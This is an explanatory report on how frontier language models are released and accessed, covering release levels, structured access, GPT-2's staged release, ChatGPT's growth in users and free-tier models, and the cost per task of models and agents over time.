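# Release policy for frontier language models and the effects of low-cost public access

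## What it means to release a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in response. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose language models at a given time, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek finishes training one, it has to decide whether people outside the company may use it and, if so, which people, through what interface, at what price and under what checks. These decisions are its release policy. They have become a public issue because one model can be used for many purposes, including crime, and because so many people can now use one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

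### Weights, inference and tokens

A language model contains a neural network, which is made up of layers of small calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights. Training means feeding the network enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The result is a very large file of numbers, which for most practical purposes is the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it, study it or train it further.

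Inference is running a trained model on new input, such as a request to a chatbot to plan a trip. Each request costs money because it occupies expensive chips (graphics processors, or GPUs) until the answer is complete. Providers measure use in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and usually charge more per token for the model's output than for the customer's input.

People outside the company can use a language model in three ways. The simplest is to type into a web page or phone app. The second is through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send the requests, so that a shop can put the model behind its customer-service chat and pay by the token. In both cases the model is hosted, meaning that the weights stay on the provider's computers and users only send requests and receive answers. The third is to download the weights and run them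 on one's own or rented machines, which is possible if the developer has made the model open-weight. The developer cannot see what people do with copies they run themselves, and it cannot take the copies back. A site that offers the weights for download can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file elsewhere still has it.

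People who use a model through a web page also get the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may include filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the model and can run it without those filters.

### Six levels of release

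*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, though arguments about release often treat a model as either open or closed. Irene Solaiman works on policy at Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. The table lists the levels, with some newer examples from Bengio and colleagues.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
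| Fully closed | Nothing to use, and perhaps no knowledge that the model exists | An experimental OpenAI model that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025, then unreleased |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system, step by step, over a period | Stable Diffusion, an image generator (2022) |
| Hosted | A web page, app or chat window | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| API | A channel for their own software, sometimes with further training of the model | Claude 4 |
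| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI |

With each level down the table, outsiders can do more to audit and research the system, but the developer has less control over its risks. Solaiman treats this as a conflict between spreading power and containing harm, and does not claim that any level resolves it.

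Staged release complicates this order because it describes a timetable, so it always ends up at one of the other levels, sometimes sooner than planned. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and meant to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Separately from the level of release, a developer chooses whether to open a model to everybody or gate it, which means admitting only selected people. Gating works tolerably for a hosted model because the developer can cancel an account. A researcher who has downloaded a model can pass the file to a colleague, so gating works badly for downloads, though it still makes the model somewhat harder to get.

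The newer scale has seven levels. It separates APIs that only let customers query a model from those that also let them fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. It also divides open releases by licence. BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than a thousand researchers, was fully open on Solaiman's scale but is one level lower on the newer one because its licence forbids certain uses.

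### Structured access

The developer of a hosted model handles every request to it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a general approach to safety on this fact. A model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Structured access means controlling that use so that users can neither do harm with the model nor get around the restrictions by changing or copying it.

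Restricting access to a language model takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are technical, such as an output filter, and others are administrative. A company that does not want customers using its model for medical diagnosis could remove medicine from the training data, or it could ask applicants what they intend to do and reject those who say diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls protect these restrictions. A user who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, so the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and guards them against theft. It may also limit each customer's requests, because a rival could otherwise collect enough answers to train an imitation.

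Shevlane thinks developers cannot prevent misuse of practical know-how by publishing only the harmless part, because no amount of it permits only good uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this difficulty with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users could not generate replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

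OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main working example in 2022. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage. It prohibited others, such as spam, and judged some case by case, such as writing social media posts. It discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but its documentation suggested that a bot limited to mathematics questions would probably be acceptable. Because requests ran through its servers, OpenAI could in principle notice if the mathematics bot started discussing elections.

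One objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to the company, which also makes money from selling access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could write the rules, as governments do for the sale of alcohol to minors. A second reply is that publishing the weights would not share out this power either, because each user would be free to do as they liked but would have no say over what others did. This is true, but users of a hosted model have no such say either, and they have less freedom. Shevlane accepts that the developer holds the power in practice until some wider system of governance takes it over, so the case for structured access depends heavily on the first reply.

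Withholding a model's weights also limits outside researchers, since many kinds of study need the weights. One proposed remedy is for the researcher to send an analysis program to the developer, which runs it on the model and returns the results.

### Why release is not the same as access

A model's place on the ladder does not determine whether a particular person can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "release" only for the decision to make something available and "access" for the practical ability to use it. The paper divides access along three axes (resourcing, technical usability and utility) and compares four models that led a Stanford University ranking in early 2025.

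Resourcing covers hardware and money. The comparison gives these approximate figures, which leave out servers, electricity and staff:

| Model | Weights | GPUs to run it locally | API price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | $200,000 to $300,000 | $5 / $16 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Open | $256,000 | $0.27 / $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Closed | Not possible | $10 / $30 |
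| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | Not possible | $3 / $15 |

The cost of the hardware needed to run a model depends on the size of its file. Stored in a compact format at one byte per weight, Llama's 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, a GPU that cost about $25,000 at the time, holds 80 gigabytes, and Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight H100s. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, the model needs 11, or 12 to process the longest documents it can handle. The recommended hardware for DeepSeek v3 was eight H200s, which have more memory and cost about $32,000 each, or about $256,000 in total.

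A person could download DeepSeek v3 for free but be unable to run it. The same person could use, through a web page, an OpenAI model whose weights nobody outside the company can legitimately obtain. At DeepSeek's API price, $256,000 would have bought about 230 billion tokens of output, far more than anyone could read.

Running an open-weight model doesn't require spending $256,000 on chips, since cloud companies rent them by the hour. Other firms can also host the model and offer it through their own web pages, and both open models in the comparison had such pages. Smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, could run on a personal computer, with some loss of quality. A hospital or a criminal group may still want to buy the chips to be independent of any provider, because sensitive data then stays in the building, the model never changes without notice, and no one monitors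 its use.

The second axis, technical usability, covers everything between a willing user and a working model, including the interface, the skill required, and the speed of the answers. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked who in the audience had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves using the programming language Python. Far fewer had hosted one, even in an audience that follows the subject closely. Eligibility also belongs on this axis. A provider may refuse users under a certain age or block whole countries, so some people cannot use a model even if it has a public web page.

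Utility is how useful a model is to someone who has access to it. Llama 3.1's documentation listed eight languages and DeepSeek v3's about seventy, a difference that matters a lot to a speaker of Amharic or Burmese. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted images, but the two open models did not. Utility also depends on how long a document the model can take in and when its training data ends.

On all three axes, whatever helps ordinary users tends to help people with bad intentions. A high price deters both students and spammers, and a good interface lets both use the model without technical skill. Supporting a new language brings in users whom the provider may have few staff able to monitor. Solaiman and colleagues identify these trade-offs but do not estimate their size.

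### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, very few by later standards, and could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose, although only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics. OpenAI took the unusual step of withholding the full model and published only a version about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, including misleading news stories and phishing messages. The decision started an argument online and a run of press coverage about research "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) argued for open-sourcing the model.

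OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and presented the delay as time for discussion. In May it began calling its approach staged release, which meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August. Partners in AI and security research received the larger versions before the public did.

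OpenAI set no numerical threshold for the May release. Its considerations included how easily various users could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others would replicate the model, how people were already using it and how much demand there was for good purposes. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Four research partners were studying the model. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed its text, the Middlebury Institute at use by extremists, the University of Oregon at bias and the University of Texas at Austin at detection. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version led it to reconsider.

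OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, 264 days after announcing it, as Synced reported in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI took the small increase since August as a reason to go ahead. Researchers at Middlebury had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a working detector would probably need to catch 99.9% or more. OpenAI also reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

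That last finding is weaker than it sounds. The public had only had access to the smaller versions, and people who run downloaded weights leave no record with the developer. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. By then the delay also offered less protection, because other organisations had released larger models since August. OpenAI wrote that it kept to its plan in order to give the field one complete test case. Shevlane would not count GPT-2 as structured access. Limiting model size is a crude safeguard, since a smaller model is also worse at harmless tasks, and once OpenAI had released a version it had no control over it.

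The company's full account is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), on which Solaiman was also the first author. It sorts possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources, with state-backed groups at the top, and notes that an easy interface can let people with little skill misuse a model. In 2019 this was mostly a warning about the future, since using GPT-2 generally meant running code. An early exception came in May, when an independent developer, Adam King, made the newly released model available through a public web page called TalktoTransformer.

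OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 by selling access through an API, keeping the weights private. OpenAI (2020) explained that sales would pay for research, that most organisations could not have run so large a model themselves, and that the company could cut off harmful uses after release, which it could not do with GPT-2. It began with a private trial for approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, crediting progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

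OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had detected state-linked hackers using its models and cut off their access. It argued that if the weights had been released, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the company. The case is a fair illustration of what hosting allows, but OpenAI sells hosted models and made the argument in a submission to a US government inquiry on open weights. In August 2025, OpenAI nonetheless released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2.

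ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview, made it free during that period and asked users for feedback. It was a GPT-3.5 model trained for conversation, and developers could already use related models through OpenAI's API. People could try ChatGPT in a web browser without programming. Other companies were holding back similar systems. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had decided against releasing its chatbot Sparrow, citing security, and Google was offering its LaMDA model only in a test environment.

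## How a public web page changes who uses a model

In the autumn of 2022, people in many countries could already use a model closely related to ChatGPT, but they had to hear of OpenAI's API, open a developer account, obtain a secret key, and write a program that sent text to the company's servers and displayed the reply. Once a trial credit ran out, they also needed a payment card. The model retained nothing between requests, so a chat program had to store the whole conversation and resend it with each new message. OpenAI's developer site did have a test page, the Playground, where account holders could type prompts without writing code, but the company designed it for developers and promoted it only to them.

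ChatGPT's web page took over these tasks. Users opened an account, typed a question and got a free answer, and the software kept track of the conversation.

Each step needed to reach a model loses some of the people who want to use it. If, for illustration, half of them gave up at each of five steps, only about 3% would reach the model, and removing the steps would make the audience 32 times as large without any change to the model. The people who give up also differ from those who carry on. Requiring programming shuts out almost everyone who can't program, however useful the model might be to them, and requiring a payment card shuts out many people in countries where few have one. So a free chat page should change who uses the model as well as how many people do. Solaiman and colleagues note that most popular models are now free to try, within limits, on a page run by the developer or a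 hosting company.

### What was new about ChatGPT

ChatGPT's launch is the best-known test of this idea because the underlying model was not very new. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". ChatGPT was most closely related to InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI had released in January 2022.

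But some of the training was new. OpenAI had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and mixed these with the InstructGPT data after converting it into dialogue. Other people then ranked alternative answers, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data made a big difference. A chat box is of little use if the model can't handle a follow-up question, so part of the improvement in the interface came from improving the model.

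The launch therefore combined a chat page, training for dialogue, free access and a product aimed at the public. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but the API model davinci-003 offers a rough comparison. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that this improved model, also trained on human feedback, came out at about the same time. Developers could build on it straight away, but it was ChatGPT that attracted a mass audience. ChatGPT had more than a million registered users by 5 December, five days after launch, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025).

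OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that the company had been paying about 200 testers to use ChatGPT before its release, which gave little sign of public demand. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and Brockman expected it to be the popular model. ChatGPT was meant to let OpenAI practice serving a language model to the public before GPT-4 came out. After the release, one system after another broke under the load, and for a while the bottleneck was the login page. Staff who had spent months with GPT-4 saw mainly the flaws of its predecessor, but most of the public had never used anything like either model.

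Before the release, staff and outside groups tried to make ChatGPT produce unwanted outputs, and trusted users had early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team did not consider the model "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 also produced the same unwanted outputs. The comparison between the models was reasonable, but it left out the change in the number of users. Agarwal said a few months later that ChatGPT's popularity had made many known problems critical.

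A second case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. Very few people had the chips to run the full model themselves. In January 2025 the company released a free phone app, and on 20 January it added R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By 27 January the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT.

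Here too, the interface only partly explains the rush. DeepSeek had offered V3 on a free chat page from the start without a similar response, and R1 was both new and widely covered in the news. Download charts also count people who try an app only once. Still, the app let the general public use a model that they could not have run from the downloadable file. It was also the part that a government could restrict. At the end of January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights.

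### How the users changed

ChatGPT had more than 100 million logged-in weekly users after one year and almost 350 million after two. By the end of July 2025 it had more than 700 million, which Chatterji and colleagues put at nearly 10% of the world's adults. On 31 July 2026, BNN Bloomberg reported OpenAI's announcement that it had more than 1 billion active users (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Two months later OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion a week, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). In December Bloomberg reported that more than 100 million of these users, or about one in twelve, pay, according to a Chinese summary by DoNews (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

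These are counts of accounts and browsers, so they somewhat overstate the number of people. Someone with two email addresses can be counted twice. Since April 2024, people have also been able to use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI counts those users by browser cookie, so a person who uses a phone and a laptop in the same week may be counted as two.

A working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the most detailed account of who these users are and what they do. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and the seventh, David Deming, was an economist at Harvard. The team had message counts for every user on the free and paid consumer plans since the launch. To find out what people were asking, they sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details,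 and a language model then sorted the messages into categories, so that no researcher read them. The team checked the sorting against human judgement on a public set of chatbot conversations.

The sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, those who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, those without a login, and those OpenAI had banned. It also omits deleted conversations and the separate plans for businesses and universities. The results describe adults using ChatGPT on personal accounts and understate its use at work.

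The clearest change is in gender, which the team estimated by matching users' first names against public lists and excluding names the lists didn't clearly classify. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the study, gives the share of typically feminine names as 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. The page was free and required no programming from the start, but the gender balance took more than two years to even out, which suggests that the interface alone doesn't explain the change.

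Most use is now outside work. The table gives daily messages on consumer plans.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift toward non-work use of ChatGPT came mostly from existing users finding new uses for it, and that the arrival of new users was a minor factor. Later arrivals sent a somewhat higher share of non-work messages, but the earliest users shifted in the same direction, and their share stayed close to the overall one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as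 many kinds of task. That sample excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, so it leaves out those who signed up and immediately lost interest.

The interface also affects what people use a model for. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the NBER sample were about computer programming, while about 10% were requests for tutoring or teaching. An earlier study of Anthropic's Claude put programming at 33% of conversations, but it counted only work-related ones. Chatterji and colleagues think that part of the gap reflects different users. Within ChatGPT, the share of technical help fell from 12% to around 5% in a year, perhaps because programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents. A study of the chat page alone would understate how much people use language models for programming.

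The age distribution of users has changed more slowly. Among adults who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 gained share in the first quarter of 2026, although those under 35 still sent the most messages.

Nearly all these figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that everyone uses its product. Its summary of the NBER study presents widening adoption as support for its view that access to AI should be a basic right. Surveys provide only a partial check, because people do not always report their own habits accurately. One survey that Chatterji and colleagues cite found that 28% of US adults used ChatGPT in late 2024, more than any other chatbot. Brockman more recently estimated, from memory, that perhaps a third of the US population uses ChatGPT every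 week.

### Countries and languages

By May 2025, according to OpenAI's summary, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This ratio alone does not show whether the gap in use between them was closing or widening. Suppose that use rises from 1% to 5% of adults in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one. Use has grown four times as fast in the poor country (400% compared with 100%), but the gap has widened from 19 percentage points to 35.

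OpenAI's data for 2026 have the same weakness, because they show growth without giving the number of users in each group. The company compares weekly users in each region with that region's level in July 2023. On this measure, use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

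A ranking of countries by messages per person is more informative. Haiti rose nine places to 82nd in the first quarter of 2026, one of the two largest gains. Tanzania climbed six places to 96th, and Papua New Guinea five to 104th. Austria was also among the fastest risers, moving from 15th to 11th. OpenAI notes that these changes "reflect relative movement, not total usage".

The gender balance of users also varies by country. People with typically feminine names now account for most use globally, and their share is especially large in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia. In Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali, use is heavily concentrated among people with masculine names. The same free page is available to men and women in Pakistan, so something other than the interface must explain the difference there. Possible explanations include differences in phone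 ownership and literacy, but the usage data cannot show which is correct.

More than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least 1 million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023. This comparison leaves out people whose languages the model handles too badly to attract that many users.

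Anthropic's figures for Claude show a stronger link between use and income. The news site DESIblitz reported that wealthy countries such as Singapore and Canada were among the heaviest users, while India, Indonesia and Nigeria used it less. Within the United States, each 1% of additional GDP was associated with 1.8% more use. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and its users differ from OpenAI's. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a panel of independent experts, looks at AI use more broadly and puts it at over half the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

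Some people can't use the page. OpenAI does not operate ChatGPT in every country, and its regional statistics leave out the countries where it doesn't. More than two billion people have no internet connection, so making a model free does not give them access, and usage statistics do not include them.

### What free users get by default

Most people use the page's default model. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users their first reasoning model, o3-mini, which they could use by pressing a button. Paying users could choose from a menu of several reasoning models. These models do much better on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, so a user who never opened the menu got noticeably worse results on such problems than the product could produce.

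OpenAI changed the default with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, a fast model answered most questions and a reasoning model answered the harder ones. A router, software that sorts incoming requests, chose between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on evidence such as which answers people preferred and when they switched models by hand. Users who reached their message limit got a smaller version of the model.

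Within days, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan, it rose from 7% to 24%. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that these figures imply few people had used the old menu. The Plus figure is especially strong evidence of this, because those subscribers were already paying for reasoning models and knew enough about the product to buy it. Altman gave the numbers just after the launch, when many people were trying out the new model, so the increase may not have lasted. The figures also measure only use of the reasoning model, not how often it helped.

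Since then OpenAI has changed what free users get several times.

| Date | Model for free users | Limit on text chats | Deeper reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Capped, then a smaller model | Automatic, through the router |
| Before August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | A variable cap in each five-hour window | Manual choice of model for paying users only |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | None, apart from checks against abuse | A Think button |
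| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | None, apart from checks against abuse | A Think button |

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the August 2026 change, which gave free users more use of Luna. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) noted that Luna was the smallest model in its family, and the larger Terra and Sol required payment. Before that, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* had described a cap for free users that could vary with the market and system load. A student who used to run out of messages halfway through an evening's revision could now keep going. But users had to press a button for deeper reasoning, and the experience before GPT-5 suggests that most people won't.

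How much free users lose by getting the smaller model depends on the task. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. Luna therefore gave such answers roughly a fifth more often than Sol. For everyday questions, the difference may be hard to notice. Brockman conceded in the Stratechery interview that people who use chat in place of a search engine do not clearly benefit from more intelligent models.

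The gap is wider for the most capable models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that when GPT-6 reached the chat page in October 2026, Plus subscribers got Sol, while free users and subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan, got Luna. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the three, answered in chat only when a user selected the Pro reasoning option. Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, including some who pay, therefore use a smaller model from the same family as the frontier model.

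Free accounts also give less access to features beyond the model itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits on uploading files, creating images, analysing data and talking by voice, and free users in some countries see advertisements. OpenAI's "dots", agents that run on Astra and continue working on a task between conversations, went first to subscribers on the Pro and Business Premium plans. At launch, OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the Pro rollout.

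## What a given level of capability costs, and who can afford it

Cost is a large part of why free ChatGPT users get GPT-6 Luna and not GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI charged API customers $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Luna. For Astra it charged $10 and $50, a hundred times as much. But the price of an answer or a working program also depends on how many tokens the model uses to produce it.

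### Cost per task

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token. Providers charge different rates for different kinds of token, so the sum has three parts:

cost per task = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cache price) + (output × output price)

Cached input is text the model has already processed in an earlier step. The provider keeps it in a ready-to-use form and charges much less for it. Output includes the answer and any reasoning before it, which the user often doesn't see.

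Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's prices as $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. At these prices, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs about 2.4 cents.

Now suppose that the same customer asks Fable to repair a fault in a large program. The model works as an agent, which means that it goes through many rounds of opening files, making changes and running tests. In every round it receives the whole history of the job so far. If each round adds 10,000 tokens to the history, the model processes 10,000 tokens in the first round, 20,000 in the second and 500,000 in the fiftieth, or 12.75 million in total. Only 500,000 of these are new. If the model also writes 50,000 tokens, the bill looks like this:

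| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 500,000 | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | 12,250,000 | $0.20 | $2.45 |
| Output | 50,000 | $40.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | 12,800,000 | | $8.45 |

The repair costs about 350 times as much as the question, at the same prices. Without the discount for cached text it would cost $104. (The example ignores a small surcharge for storing text in the cache.)

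In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software faults, four times per fault. The agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. On average, a model's most expensive run on a fault cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same fault differed by a factor of 30. Success levelled off at moderate cost, and the expensive runs often involved repeatedly opening and editing the same files. The models also underestimated their token use when asked to predict it, so customers can't easily get a quote in advance, and they pay for failed attempts too.

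Bai and colleagues found that input made up most of the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a different breakdown for the Chinese model Kimi K3 at low effort. Cached input was 90% of the tokens but 27% of the spending, while output was under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the spending. The balance depends on the provider's discount for cached text. Outside agent work, reasoning is often the main expense. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up about 95% of the generated-token cost of the median reasoning run, and the answer made up the rest.

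A model with cheap tokens can therefore be expensive to use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, publishes the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices, $10 and $50, but a task cost $6.24 with Astra and $13.04 with Fable. Anthropic then cut its prices by a fifth for Fable 5.2, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a cost of $26.54 per task, about twice that of Fable 5.1. The comparison is not exact because the company slightly revised the index in between. Fable 5.2 was also more capable, scoring 65, compared with 58 for the best model in October.

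The previous version, Fable 5.1, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. It kept the base price of Fable 5, and Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Yet a task cost 20% more, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons.

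Customers have some control over the cost of a task because they can choose the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest setting, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04. Customers can also choose another model, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 for $1.27 a task.

### Two opposite trends

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

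The data cover April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, the team took its benchmark scores and token counts from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They multiplied the tokens by the lowest price any provider was charging at the time, which they recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. For the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the equation

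log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where "price" is the cost of running the whole benchmark once. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 90% to 99% counts as a much bigger step than going from 50% to 59%. The important number is β₂, which gives the change in price over time between models with the same score. A β₂ of −1.67 per year, for instance, means that the price falls by a factor of 5.3 each year, because e^1.67 is about 5.3.

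The main estimates use only the best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Subject | Yearly price fall, best-value models (90% interval) | Yearly price fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0 times |
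| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6 times |

The headline range applies to a customer who always switches to the best deal, so someone who picks models without much regard to price benefits less. Software repair is the only one of the three benchmarks that resembles the long agent jobs on which people now spend the most, but its estimate rests on only 13 data points, and the interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

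Prices also fell unevenly, by a factor of 31 a year among models in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7 in the lowest. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, because competition between hosting companies should keep prices close to costs. The best-value open-weight models became about 4.6 times cheaper each year. After allowing for cheaper chips, the team attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

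Epoch AI's own analysis, by Cottier and colleagues in 2025, estimated that prices were falling much faster, by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 a year depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. First, Epoch AI tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for newer models using more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses four times as many, a task is only 2.5 times cheaper. Second, Epoch AI's data included the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Third, it covered far fewer models for each benchmark. The first reason matters most for predicting what a task will cost.

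The cost of running record-setting models rose because each improvement took so much more computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much of it, the record-setting model costs ten times as much to run. At a constant test cost, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast. On the other two benchmarks, higher spending explained much less of the progress. Only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark during the period, so the range of 3 to 18 is rough, but the direction of the trend fits what happened with Fable in 2026.

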